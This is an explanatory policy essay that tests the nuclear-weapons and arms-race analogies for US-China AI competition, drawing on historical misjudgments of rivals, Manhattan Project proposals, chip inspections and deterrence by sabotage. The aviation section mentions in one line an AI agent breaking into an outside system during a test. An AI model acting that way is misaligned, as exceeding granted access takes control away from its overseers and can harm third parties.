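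### Which contest deserves the name?

Only the military competition between the United States and China could plausibly be called an arms race. Both countries are arming, and each plans partly with the other in mind. But the competition doesn't meet the strict definition, because Congress seems unlikely to provide most of the money for the largest American increase, officials justify that increase mainly by a war in Europe, and outsiders cannot measure China's efforts. The term would fit if the United States spent something like the requested $54 billion a year for several years and China responded with a comparable build-up. Someone using the term in the biologists' sense could reasonably apply it already to the competition in speed, at least as a warning.

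The commercial contest and the race to AGI are both technology races, and the race to AGI is for now mainly between companies. Governments could turn it into something closer to an arms race by taking over the leading laboratories or building AGI mainly for their armed forces. Until they do, the arms-race comparison is a poor basis for judging most of the laws it has helped to defeat or weaken. California's SB 1047, for example, would have had very little effect on the Pentagon's drones.

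## What does the comparison with nuclear weapons get right and wrong?

Commentators have likened AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution and contact with extraterrestrials, but the comparison with nuclear weapons appears to have prevailed, as Gibbons notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026). AI could be as dangerous as nuclear weapons even if nobody were racing to build it, so doubts about a US-China arms race don't settle whether the comparison is a good one.

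### How to test a historical analogy

The Harvard scholars Richard Neustadt and Ernest May set out a method for using history in decisions in *Thinking in Time* (1986). They had studied officials who went straight from a new problem to a plan, guided by whichever past event they happened to remember. As Donato explains in *A Framework for Foresight* (2024), the main remedy was to write lists before choosing what to do. Officials list what they know about the situation, what is unclear and what they are presuming. When somebody brings up a past case, they list how it resembles the present one and how it differs. May thought a group with fewer than three of each should keep talking. An outline of the method published by NASA includes another useful step, asking what new evidence would change a presumption.

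Neustadt and May's model case was the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy's advisers considered comparisons with the Suez crisis and the Berlin blockade and dropped them. They gave more weight to a comparison between a surprise air strike on Cuba and Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, which helped persuade Kennedy not to strike at once. Cuba in 1962 was very little like Hawaii in 1941, but the advisers used the comparison only to judge whether attacking without warning was moral.

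Lyndon Johnson's government used analogies less carefully when it decided to fight in Vietnam. Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, studied that decision through interviews and declassified documents. He found that officials used analogies to think through their decisions as well as to justify them. The three that mattered most were Korea, Munich, and Dien Bien Phu, where France lost its own war in Vietnam in 1954. At Munich in 1938, Britain let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. "To give in = another Munich," Johnson wrote to himself, although his friend Senator Mike Mansfield repeatedly told him that Vietnam was not like Munich.

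An analogy like Munich is attractive because it seems to answer several questions at once. *Beware of Munich* (Khong, 2021) lists them as how much is at stake, whether acting is right, what to do, and whether it will work. Munich's answer to the last question was a guess, since nobody knows whether a firmer Britain would have stopped Hitler. A politician who calls for a Manhattan Project for AI similarly assumes that an enemy may develop the technology first, that the technology will decide who wins, and that a crash programme will succeed.

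Neustadt and May's first list sorts these assumptions into what is known, unclear and presumed. We know that private companies build most of the leading models, that very few factories make the best chips, and that Chinese models trail American ones by months. It is unclear when anyone will build AGI or whether the first to do so would gain a lasting advantage. The idea that Beijing is racing to build it first is a rather weak presumption. Signs that China was concentrating its computing power in a single state project would be good reason to take it more seriously.

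### Likenesses and differences

The table below applies the second list. Many of its entries come from *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), which collects comparisons from 43 works on the nuclear age's lessons for AI.

| | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Destroying or deterring an enemy | Most kinds of mental work, some of it military |
| **Who builds it** | Governments | Mainly companies |
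| **Scarce inputs** | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips |
| **Ease of copying** | Every bomb needs its own material | Anyone who has a trained model's files can copy them at almost no cost |
| **Visibility to inspectors** | Inspectors can measure and count nuclear material | Inspectors can see a large data centre, but not easily what its chips are doing |
| **Agreement about the danger** | Nearly everyone has agreed since Hiroshima that the bomb is catastrophic | Experts and governments disagree about how great the danger is |
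| **Who can misuse it** | The few governments that have it | Anyone with access to a capable model |

Nuclear weapons and AI are most alike in their need for scarce inputs. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), a nuclear explosion and a large language model both require a limited set of physical ingredients, which a government can control. Much of this similarity disappears once a model has been trained, because it is easy to copy. A thief who steals a bomb design still has to find plutonium, whereas a stolen model is already complete and needs only enough chips to run it. People can also remove a model's safeguards cheaply, according to the Bulletin. Controls on chips are therefore most useful before a model exists, and afterwards the task is to keep its files secret.

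AI and nuclear weapons differ just as much in who builds them. According to the Bulletin, companies produced 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments produced two. A government could stop building nuclear weapons by ordering its own staff to stop, but to stop AI development it would have to pass laws, which the companies could lobby against.

People disagree about the danger of AI partly because of the evidence. After August 1945, nobody needed a forecast to know what an atomic bomb does to a city. Warnings about AI are still mostly forecasts, although they now come from people close to the work. In July 2026, leading technologists warned that "they could be close to automating AI research", according to Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026). Two months later, President Trump was playing down such warnings. This difference in evidence shouldn't be given too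 much weight, though, because the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of atomic bombs even though they agreed that the bomb was terrible.

Critics also disagree about whether the comparison makes people too frightened or too calm. CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* argues that equating AI with a nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous. In *Against historic normalization*, by contrast, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) observes that the nuclear story ends with the race under control, so people who invoke it comfort themselves without noticing. An official could easily make both mistakes by preparing only for a sudden catastrophe and assuming that deterrence will prevent it because it did last time.

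### Command and safety

Gibbons thinks that debate about the analogy has neglected three subjects, which are command, safety and the Manhattan Project framing.

She finds a real likeness in command, since in both cases a great deal depends on one person's judgment. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of a leading AI company can likewise decide to release a model that may eventually harm millions of people. Missiles kill within about half an hour, while a released model does damage later, through the people who misuse it. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree to a launch. The equivalent for AI would be to require the consent of somebody outside the company before it releases a dangerous model. The White House Accord of September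 2026 asks for external evaluators but doesn't give them the power to stop a release.

Safety means different things in the two fields. Engineers who make a warhead safe are mostly trying to prevent it from exploding by accident or without authority, and the warhead otherwise sits in storage. An AI company has to worry about a product that millions of people are using at any moment, for purposes the company never considered, and that may behave in ways it didn't intend.

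Nuclear power is a better guide here than nuclear weapons. One of the works in Hatz's review recommends "affirmative safety", a principle of modern nuclear regulation under which operators must show that certain risks are below a set threshold. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would have federal agencies define hazard levels for AI models and set safeguards for each, much as the Department of Energy does for nuclear facilities. Independent examiners would work inside the companies. But AI risks are harder to measure. An engineer can estimate how often a reactor's cooling will fail from the record of its pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable figures for the parts of a language model. An AI regulator could still require existing tests, but it would have to treat a pass as much weaker evidence than a nuclear regulator would.

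### Does an analogy have to be accurate to be useful?

Hatz accepts most of the differences in the table and defends the analogy anyway. She sorted the 43 works by the problem they address:

1. Some study the early years of a dangerous technology, such as the physicist Leo Szilard's efforts to keep research on nuclear fission secret.
2. Others are about strategy between rival states, including arms races and deterrence.
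3. Others propose international institutions and agreements, and worry above all about verification.
4. The newest group looks to nuclear power and other risky industries for domestic safety rules.

She argues that the comparison has three uses that don't depend on AI being much like nuclear weapons. It provides concepts, such as deterrence, for describing how rivals behave, and warnings about what won't work. And because serious people once proposed putting all dangerous nuclear activity under an international body, it makes equally bold ideas about AI easier to discuss.

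Some of this is clearly right. A list of differences can't refute an analogy by itself, since any two cases differ. USIP's *The Perils of a Cold War Analogy for Today's U.S.-China Rivalry* quotes the historian David Hackett Fischer, who called a perfect analogy "a contradiction in terms". Kennedy's use of Pearl Harbor also supports Hatz, because the two cases had little in common beyond the point at issue.

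But that point does have to match, which requires more likeness than Hatz suggests. One of her examples of a warning is the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and the lesson for AI is that rivals will reject any plan that seems to do the same. That lesson holds only if China today would react as the Soviet Union did, for similar reasons. Concepts have the same limitation. Whether deterrence would work for AI depends on whether each side can see what the other is doing and can still hit back after being attacked.

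Hatz's other kind of warning, that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI, does come from the differences between the two technologies. But someone who knows that software is easy to copy could reach many of these conclusions without studying nuclear history.

Her method also can't show how often the analogy misleads. She included only works that drew on nuclear history and made recommendations about AI, so scholars who looked at that history and found nothing useful would not be among the 43. Scholars also attach caveats that politicians drop. The history of bold proposals may have made international control of AI easier to imagine, but it has also made it easier to imagine a crash programme to develop AI before rivals do.

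### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional commission, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

There is a reasonable case for a government project. It could put the best researchers and chips in one well-guarded place, which would make models harder to steal. It could also end the competition between American companies, so none of them would be tempted to skip tests to beat the others.

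Money is a poor reason, however. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at around $30 billion in today's dollars, while investors in Stargate, a single private data-centre venture, have promised between $100 billion and $500 billion. The goal is also much vaguer. The wartime physicists were trying to make a bomb explode and could tell when they had succeeded. There is no agreed test for AGI, so the managers of a project to acquire it could keep treating it as an emergency for as long as they chose.

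Secrecy may not work either. Hatz reports an argument by the philosopher Toby Ord, who notes that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project. Ord thinks that key ideas would leak from an equally secure AI project, leaving rival teams close behind and very little time for safety work. Such a project could still protect the model files, which may be worth doing, but a government can require companies to guard their files without taking over the companies.

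The most serious objection is that openly starting a race could provoke rivals. AI Frontiers uses the name "Manhattan Trap" for the danger that a race to superintelligence would undermine the security of the country that started it. The original Manhattan Project was secret, and the United States was already at war, so starting it carried little risk of provoking Germany. The commission, by contrast, published its recommendation in peacetime. A government that announced it was seeking a technology that could overturn the military balance would give China the best reason yet to start its own project.

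Supporters of a central project have responses to the worry about safety. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* describes a project in which the heads of the top companies would meet to disclose their plans in confidence and write shared safety protocols. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes that the project's board approve limits on how much authority AI systems could have over research, and that oversight increase as those systems speed up the research.

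These safeguards are sensible, but they support central control more than racing. A project Congress founded to win a race would face pressure to loosen them whenever China seemed close. It would also worsen the problem Gibbons identified, because one official could end up making a decision now divided among the heads of several companies. She concludes that the United States needs to give its government time and space to deal with the threats from advanced AI, and a programme "dedicated to racing" would make that harder.

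### An inspection agency for AI

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. A country declares what material it has, and inspectors visit to measure it and compare their results with the declaration. Sam Altman and others at OpenAI have called for an international agency on that scale to oversee the most powerful AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*.

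AI Frontiers objects that AI is a general-purpose technology and that the comparison with nuclear weapons makes the spread of models seem easier to control than it is. Hatz found similar doubts in most works on the subject. Inspectors can't track software the way they track uranium, companies move much faster than international bodies, and the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules.

The usual reply is that inspectors should check the chips. Hatz cites a 2023 study by Mauricio Baker, who examined nuclear verification and concluded that the problems for AI could be reduced to a level inspectors have handled before, if they concentrate on hardware and governments develop the methods in advance. Countries would declare their stocks of advanced chips, and inspectors would check how the largest clusters are used. The few companies that make the chips could supply sales records to compare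 with the declarations.

Limits on chips, checked by inspectors, might work for the training of the very largest models. Chips are harder to find than nuclear material because they give off no radiation, but thousands of them in one building are easier to detect because they need a great deal of power and cooling. The limits would need frequent revision, however, because better methods allow developers to train an equally capable model with fewer chips, whereas the amount of plutonium in a bomb changes little from decade to decade. Chip inspections also can't stop a model from spreading once somebody has published its files.

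Enthusiasts for the IAEA also tend to overlook that its inspections mainly constrain countries that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The American and Soviet arsenals grew enormously while it was operating. A similar agency might help keep dangerous AI from spreading to more countries, but it would need powers the IAEA never had over the United States and the Soviet Union to restrain the United States and China.

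The technical work is still worth starting now. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) recommends doing it even while a political agreement seems unlikely, and proposes an exchange between verification experts. It also warns against planning for the worst case. An inspection system can miss some cheating and still be useful, provided it would catch significant cheating early enough for others to respond.

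### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang adapt nuclear deterrence to AI. During the Cold War, neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return, a situation known as mutual assured destruction. The paper proposes "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". As Hatz describes it, each power's AI infrastructure would be vulnerable to attack by the others, which might deter any of them from seeking dominance through superintelligence.

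In the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing have in mind, a state scores 4 if it races alone and 3 if both sides show restraint. A threat of sabotage could remove the advantage of racing. Suppose, for illustration, that these scores measure how much each outcome is worth to a state, and that a state whose project is sabotaged gets 1. If a state that races alone has a probability *p* of being sabotaged, its expected score is 4 − 3*p*, which is lower than the 3 from mutual restraint when *p* is greater than one third.

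The result changes if a rival can mistake an ordinary data centre for a secret project. Suppose this gives a state that holds back a 25 per cent chance of being sabotaged anyway. Restraint is then worth only 2.5, and *p* must exceed one half before racing stops being attractive. A threat deters only if a state is much safer from attack when it holds back, so the attacker needs to know which states are racing.

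Under nuclear deterrence, a country can wait until it has been attacked before retaliating, because a nuclear attack is hard to miss and its own missiles can be hidden in submarines. A country that fears a rival's superintelligence, however, has to strike before the rival finishes, and it can only guess when that will be. If it believes that superintelligence would be decisive, waiting is dangerous. This makes a mistaken attack more likely, and the targets would probably be in a country with nuclear weapons.

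Supporters can reply that a state could begin with a cyberattack that interrupts training and does no lasting damage, rather than with bombing. It could also tell its rivals in advance which actions would provoke an attack. These steps would make the policy less reckless, but the state would still need much of the information that inspections provide in order to know whether a rival had taken one of those actions.

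Hatz's review also describes an opposing proposal from 2022, in which Seth Baum and colleagues suggested that rival AI powers might coexist fairly peacefully if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. If those threats were credible, the threat of sabotage would deter rivals much less. Both proposals apply deterrence theory to AI, so choosing between them also requires knowing whether an unstopped AI project is more dangerous than a war over data centres. Relying on sabotage as a policy would be unwise while that is uncertain, though governments should expect their rivals to consider it.

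### Electricity, aviation and medicines

People who compare AI with electricity usually reach very different conclusions. Most of the benefit of electricity comes later, as factories and households find uses for it, so a country doesn't win by being first to generate it. Governments regulate those uses through wiring codes, appliance standards and rules for power companies. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) draws similar lessons from industrialisation. It recommends retraining, wage insurance and policies to keep markets competitive, because workers often lost their jobs well before most people saw the benefits.

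The weakness of comparing AI with electrification is that AI might help someone make a biological weapon, which no appliance could do. Chakravorti (2026) argues in Foreign Policy that AI should be compared with nuclear weapons instead because it carries similar systemic risks and requires similar coordination. But one comparison need not cover every use of AI. Makrehchi would leave most uses to familiar tools such as standards, audits and liability law, and keep tighter measures, including staged release and the ability to shut a system down, for the extreme cases.

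In aviation, airlines report crashes and near misses, investigators work out the causes, and regulators change the rules for everyone. Some of the works in Hatz's review propose learning from AI accidents in the same way, and one suggests that developers decide in advance which events they must report. This should work well for frequent, limited failures, such as an AI agent breaking into an outside system during a test, but would help much less with a catastrophe that could happen only once.

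AI models could be tested before release, as medicines are. A drug company has to show a regulator that its product is safe and effective enough for a stated use, starting with small trials and moving to larger ones. An AI company could similarly release a model to a few users first. But a general model is harder to test because it has no single purpose, whereas a drug trial can concentrate on one disease and a few doses. Regulators would probably have to choose a few dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons, and require evidence on those.

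Neither example shows how a government should deal with a foreign rival, but a government can adopt either approach without waiting for a treaty. LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that such domestic measures should come first. They consider governing the technology at home both harder and more urgent than designing an international framework, for AI as for nuclear weapons.

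## Were past races driven by mistaken beliefs about the rival?

The Manhattan Project, which some Americans now want to copy for AI, began as a race against Germany. Germany abandoned the race in 1942, but American officials took more than two years to be sure of it. In the 1950s the United States overestimated Soviet bomber and missile forces, and in the 1980s several Western governments were alarmed by a Japanese computer project that later fell short of its goals. But before the First World War, Germany really was building a battle fleet against Britain, although the British still got the numbers wrong.

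### The German bomb

Scientists in Germany had been the first to split uranium, in 1938, and many people thought the Germans might be up to two years ahead, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. American fears peaked in mid-1942. The physicist Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, wrote in June that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Wellerstein (2015) points out in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* that Compton had no intelligence about German work. Compton assumed that German physicists were as capable and well informed as his own.

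At about the time Compton was writing, the Germans concluded that a bomb would take an immense effort beyond their means, and that nobody else was likely to succeed either. They continued modest research into reactors.

The Allies learned this gradually. By the end of 1943 British intelligence, which had a spy in a German scientific publishing house, had concluded that the German project was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, was not satisfied and replied in January 1944 that the Allies first had to explain away reports that Germany had enough uranium. In February the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told a few congressmen that "we are probably in a race with the enemy", but by June he was describing the race in the past tense. That November Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific leader of a mission that followed the Allied armies into captured laboratories,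 concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. Groves seems to have kept some doubts until the Allies had seized the German scientists and their equipment the following spring.

The programme did not slow down. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, sailed for home on Christmas Eve 1944, the only scientist there to leave once Germany was out of the race. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 memoir, he says that he had joined so that Hitler would not be the only one with a bomb, and that he no longer had a reason to be there. Groves had also shocked him in March 1944 by remarking over dinner that the real aim was to subdue the Soviets. Some of his colleagues stayed because they wanted to see whether their calculations were right, or because a bomb might save American lives in the war with Japan. Others feared for their careers. He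 thought most were content to let somebody else decide how to use their work.

The Manhattan Project would not have started without the fear of Germany, but by 1944 it had enough other purposes to continue. In *Are you really in a race?*, Haydn Belfield suggests that the mistake about Germany may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade. That is speculative, and the fear was reasonable at first, because the United States and Germany were in similar positions until 1942. It is harder to explain why so few people reconsidered the project when the evidence changed.

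### The bomber and missile gaps

Between 1954 and 1957, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets had hundreds of long-range bombers, and the American bomber fleet grew to more than 2,500 over the same years. Belfield notes that the Soviets had 30 M-4 bombers in 1956 and built only 93 in total. The M-4 was not their only long-range bomber, however.

The missile gap was a bigger mistake. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, that October. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and the CIA's missile analysts accepted this as fact. A year later the American agencies approved a forecast of how many ICBM launchers the Soviets would have. Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a declassified CIA history,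 set it beside the numbers that analysts established afterwards:

| | Actual launchers | Agencies' forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mid-1960** | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| **Mid-1961** | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| **Mid-1962** | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| **Mid-1963** | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

Even the low end of the American forecast for Soviet ICBMs in mid-1961 was 35 times too high. The first Soviet ICBM was a good space rocket but a poor weapon, because it was huge and its fuel could not stay in its tanks for long. In about 1958 the Soviets apparently decided to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller successor. American analysts saw the Soviets still testing the first missile and assumed that deployment would follow.

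There were signs that the estimates of the Soviet missile force were wrong. A panel of experts had expected 20 to 30 more missile tests by July 1959, but by August the Soviets had carried out only 15. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, estimated that a large missile force would require up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody could find any trace of them. The Air Force said American intelligence was missing the evidence.

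Satellites began photographing the Soviet Union in August 1960, and in April 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax. That September, US intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet long-range missile launchers to between 10 and 25. According to the US State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which reproduces the estimate, the head of Air Force intelligence still believed there were about 50. The agencies' forecast for mid-1963 also improved, to between 75 and 125 launchers. The Air Force expected about 250, and the true figure was 91.

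The United States had roughly forty operational ICBMs when it learned the truth, but it kept building and had more than 1,000 by 1967. The Soviets were building too, and a later estimate published by the US State Department put their total at 205 to 235 launchers in mid-1964. The build-up the Americans had feared did happen, several years later than they expected. Some of it may have been a reaction to American missiles, but Penkovsky had warned in 1961 that many Soviet missiles would come eventually.

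### Japan's Fifth Generation

In the early 1980s Japan launched a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers, which would reason with stored knowledge. Kazuhiro Fuchi, one of its leaders, later recalled that the early publicity was sensational. According to KubeDojo's *The Japanese Threat*, an online history, other countries felt threatened because they worried about Japanese industrial policy and about losing the next kind of computer to Japan. Rival programmes soon followed, including the American research consortium MCC, Europe's ESPRIT and Britain's Alvey, which *Project START* lists as responses to "Japan's challenge".

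Historians of the period often add the Strategic Computing Initiative, a ten-year, billion-dollar programme that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began in 1983. It paid for the self-driving vehicle, pilot's assistant and naval battle system that Edward Geist later cited as proof that an AI arms race was already old. It is the closest precedent in AI, but Japan was only part of the reason for it. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) justified the programme by citing "critical problems in defense", and Gizmodo's *DARPA Tried to Build Skynet in the 1980s* reports that many of those involved thought the Soviet Union was the larger issue. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, won over Washington by promising specific applications, according to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*. Veterans of the programme disagreed about its goals when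 Roland and Shiman interviewed them for *Strategic Computing* (2002). Japan probably made the money easier to get, but the programme also had a military justification that did not depend on Japan.

The Japanese project was real and known to exist, but Western observers overestimated its chance of success. By 1992 it had missed its goals and was a commercial failure, according to *The Billion-Dollar Gamble That Spooked the West*, an online account. Spying could not have revealed this in 1983, because the Japanese researchers didn't know the project would fail either. Strategic Computing gave way to plans for high-performance computing around 1992, apparently because of budgets and politics in Washington rather than a reassessment of the threat from Japan.

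### The Anglo-German naval race

Germany passed navy laws in 1898 and 1900 to build a fleet with two large warships for every three of Britain's. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who planned the fleet, hoped it would force Britain to accept Germany as an equal world power. Some historians argue that the British Admiralty was more worried about France and Russia, and used the German fleet to get money out of the Treasury. Seligmann (2016) rejects this in *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage*. His best evidence is that Britain had ordered 32 of the latest battleships by August 1914 and stationed all of them facing Germany. Dirk Bönker, in 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015), thinks France and Russia mattered more to British planners until after 1906, when Germany became a primary concern.

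This race was real, but the British still had a false alarm. Early in 1909 the Admiralty warned the cabinet that Germany was secretly ordering dreadnoughts, the newest and largest battleships, ahead of its published timetable. The Admiralty had expected Germany to have 13 by the spring of 1912, when Britain would have 18, but now it feared 17 or even 21. Britain had ordered only two dreadnoughts in 1908, and the public demanded eight more under the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait". In the spring of 1912 Germany had ten dreadnoughts, three fewer than the Admiralty had expected before the alarm.

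The Admiralty's reports of early German orders had a real basis. Seligmann shows in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* that they came from several sources, and Tirpitz admitted in March 1909 that he had promised two contracts early, which he said was to get a better price. But the Admiralty wrongly inferred that ships begun early would be finished early. German yards still took 36 to 40 months to complete a large warship, partly because one group of firms made nearly all the armour plate and often delivered it late. British officers who had toured the yards and gun factories were impressed by their capacity but knew little about these delays.

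Britain didn't stop building when the German total turned out lower than forecast. At the outbreak of war, Britain had 45 dreadnought-type ships built or under construction and Germany had 26, so British policy achieved its aim despite the wrong forecast. Bönker doesn't think the naval race caused the decision for war in 1914, but he thinks it made the two countries more hostile and diplomacy harder.

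### How the numbers get too high

When a rival is secretive, analysts have to fill the gaps with assumptions, and the most convenient one is that the rival will behave as they would. Compton assumed this of German physicists. CIA analysts used American missile bases to work out what Soviet ones would need. This helped because it showed how much construction the analysts should have been able to see. But they also expected the Soviets to deploy a missile simply because the Soviets kept testing it.

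Secrecy also makes it hard to prove that a programme does not exist. Groves and the Air Force could always say that spies had missed something. A secretive rival may also exaggerate its strength. Khrushchev gained prestige from missiles he did not have, but was worse off when the Americans built real ones.

The people who estimate a rival's strength often gain from high figures. In the American estimate of August 1960, the Air Force predicted 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963, the CIA's director about 400, and the Army and Navy 200. The Air Force operated America's bombers and most of its long-range missiles, so a large Soviet force was a reason to give it more money. Parkinson and Potter say that the estimate's 36 dissenting footnotes supported the services' short-term interests. Self-interest can explain much of the spread between the forecasts, but not the whole error, since even the Army and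 Navy guessed more than twice the true number.

The businessman in the 1909 scare was H. H. Mulliner, the manager of the Coventry Ordnance Works, which made naval guns. Arming All Sides' *Mulliner & The Big Navy Scare*, published by a campaign against the arms trade, stresses that he met the prime minister ten days before the government published its enlarged naval budget. But the Admiralty had long treated Mulliner as a biased source, and its senior officers had signed a statement about the German ships in January, well before that meeting. They relied far more on Sir Trevor Dawson, who walked out on the ice at Danzig to look into a closed shipyard. Dawson was a former naval officer and a senior manager at Vickers, which sold guns and ships to the Admiralty. His report was accurate, but Vickers also stood to gain from it, as Mulliner's firm did.

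These mistakes can happen without anyone lying. Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy in 1909, plainly believed the warnings, since he had made his name by opposing military spending and yet risked his career to demand more battleships.

Worst-case planning is the most defensible source of error. Suppose that ignoring a real enemy programme would do harm *L*, that racing would prevent this harm, and that racing costs *C*. A government should race if the probability that the programme is real is greater than *C*/*L*. If the harm is fifty times the cost, any chance above 2 per cent is enough. Groves reasoned in roughly this way in January 1944, which seems reasonable given that the enemy was Hitler.

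But besides using up money, a race may provoke the rival or bring a dangerous technology into the world sooner. If those harms raise *C* to half of *L*, the government should race only when the threat is more likely than not. The calculation is also no evidence that the threat is likely. Treating a threat worth preparing for as a likely one did real damage in the missile debate. In 1959 the defence secretary, Neil McElroy, told Congress that the Soviets might soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. A year later his successor said there was no gap, because the agencies now estimated what the Soviets intended to build rather than what they could build. Senators were furious about the change, although the new method was better and its estimates were still far too high.

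### When the rival was ahead of schedule

Counting only false alarms would make fear of a rival look more mistaken than it was, so a fair test would also include cases where a government was too relaxed. The best-known example is the Soviet atomic bomb, first tested on 29 August 1949. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, found that five days earlier the CIA had repeated its view that the most probable date was mid-1953 and the earliest possible date mid-1950. According to the National Security Archive, the agency's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, argued after the test that the error was only "a few months". This understated the error, since the test came about ten months before even the earliest date and almost four years before the most probable one.

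The CIA's forecast of the first Soviet bomb got worse as its analysts worked on it. In 1946 they expected it between 1950 and 1953, but they later leaned towards 1953 because they thought the Soviets were short of uranium. The United States and Britain had bought up most of the world's rich ore and restricted exports of equipment, and the analysts believed these controls were working. But the Soviets were mining poorer ore in the Ural Mountains. They also had the help of spies and German scientists, and knew from Hiroshima that a bomb would work.

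The CIA had good evidence that something was wrong with its forecast. Fresh information from inside a chemical works at Bitterfeld in eastern Germany showed that it was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, while the whole United States produced only 3 to 5 tons a year. The only plausible use for that much calcium was making uranium metal, and it was enough to make up to 60 tons a month. The analysts saw that this implied two large reactors, but they trusted an old geological estimate instead and decided that the Soviets could not have the ore to run them.

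The Soviet thermonuclear test of August 1953 also came sooner than Americans expected, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. Germany underestimated its rival too when it assumed in 1942 that the Americans would fail to build an atomic bomb. Belfield, who uses the atomic and missile gaps as warnings about AI, acknowledges that intelligence agencies have both overestimated and underestimated rivals.

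The two kinds of error may be connected. The government broke up the CIA office responsible for the 1949 forecast the following year, and the foremost complaint against the office was that it had failed to predict the Soviet bomb. In January 1960 senators cross-examined the CIA's director for hours because he had lowered an estimate. An analyst who remembered both events would have had good reason to guess high, though nobody has shown that this is why the missile forecasts were wrong.

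### Judging China's AI programme

We can't infer from these cases how likely it is that Americans are overestimating China, because there are too few of them and people remember them for how large the mistakes were. But they show that "is China racing?" combines several questions. Germany was not trying to build a bomb in time for the war, the Soviets were building missiles more slowly than the Americans thought, and Japan was trying hard at something that didn't work. A government could be right that China wants AGI and still be badly wrong about when, or whether, it will succeed.

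Outsiders can answer some of these questions better than others. Anyone can test the models that Chinese companies release, so estimates of a gap of several months have a much firmer basis than the missile forecasts did. Plans and unreleased models are harder to assess. Large data centres are visible, as missile sites were, but the Admiralty misjudged how fast Germany would build ships even though British naval attachés had toured many German shipyards in the years before 1909.

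The Soviet bomb is the most useful warning for people who think China is too far behind to matter. American officials in the late 1940s believed that they controlled the scarce supply of uranium and that their export controls were holding the Soviet Union back. Advanced chips now play a similar part in American policy. If Chinese developers found ways to do more with fewer or weaker chips, an analyst who counted only chips could repeat the officials' mistake.

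Belfield fears the opposite mistake, that people who care about AI safety will come to believe in an "AGI gap" and support a crash programme that speeds up the technology they consider dangerous. He advises finding out whether there is a race before joining it. That advice is sound, but the four cases suggest that when the information arrives matters as much as what it shows. The Manhattan Project, the American missile programme and the British battleship programme all continued after the facts became known, because by then each had other reasons to exist. A government that starts a crash AI programme because of China should decide at the outset what evidence would lead it to stop.

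## When have rivals agreed to limit a dangerous technology?

A government can slow down on its own if it learns that its rival is not racing, but if both are racing they need an agreement, and such agreements are rare. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) reviews attempts from ancient bans on poison to modern treaties. It concludes that states must want the limit, which mostly means that the weapon's military value is low compared with the harm or instability they expect from it. Each state must also know what the agreement forbids, be able to comply, and be able to see whether others are complying. Agreement is easier when fewer countries are needed. Legal form seems to matter little, since states have broken binding treaties and kept informal understandings.

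The history of nuclear weapons suggests another condition, which is whether the parties start from roughly equal positions.

### Szilárd's attempt to keep fission secret

The Hungarian physicist Leó Szilárd began thinking about a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone split uranium. He warned the British government that a chain reaction might lead to bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones. In 1935 he suggested that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work, and the idea of keeping science secret was foreign to them.

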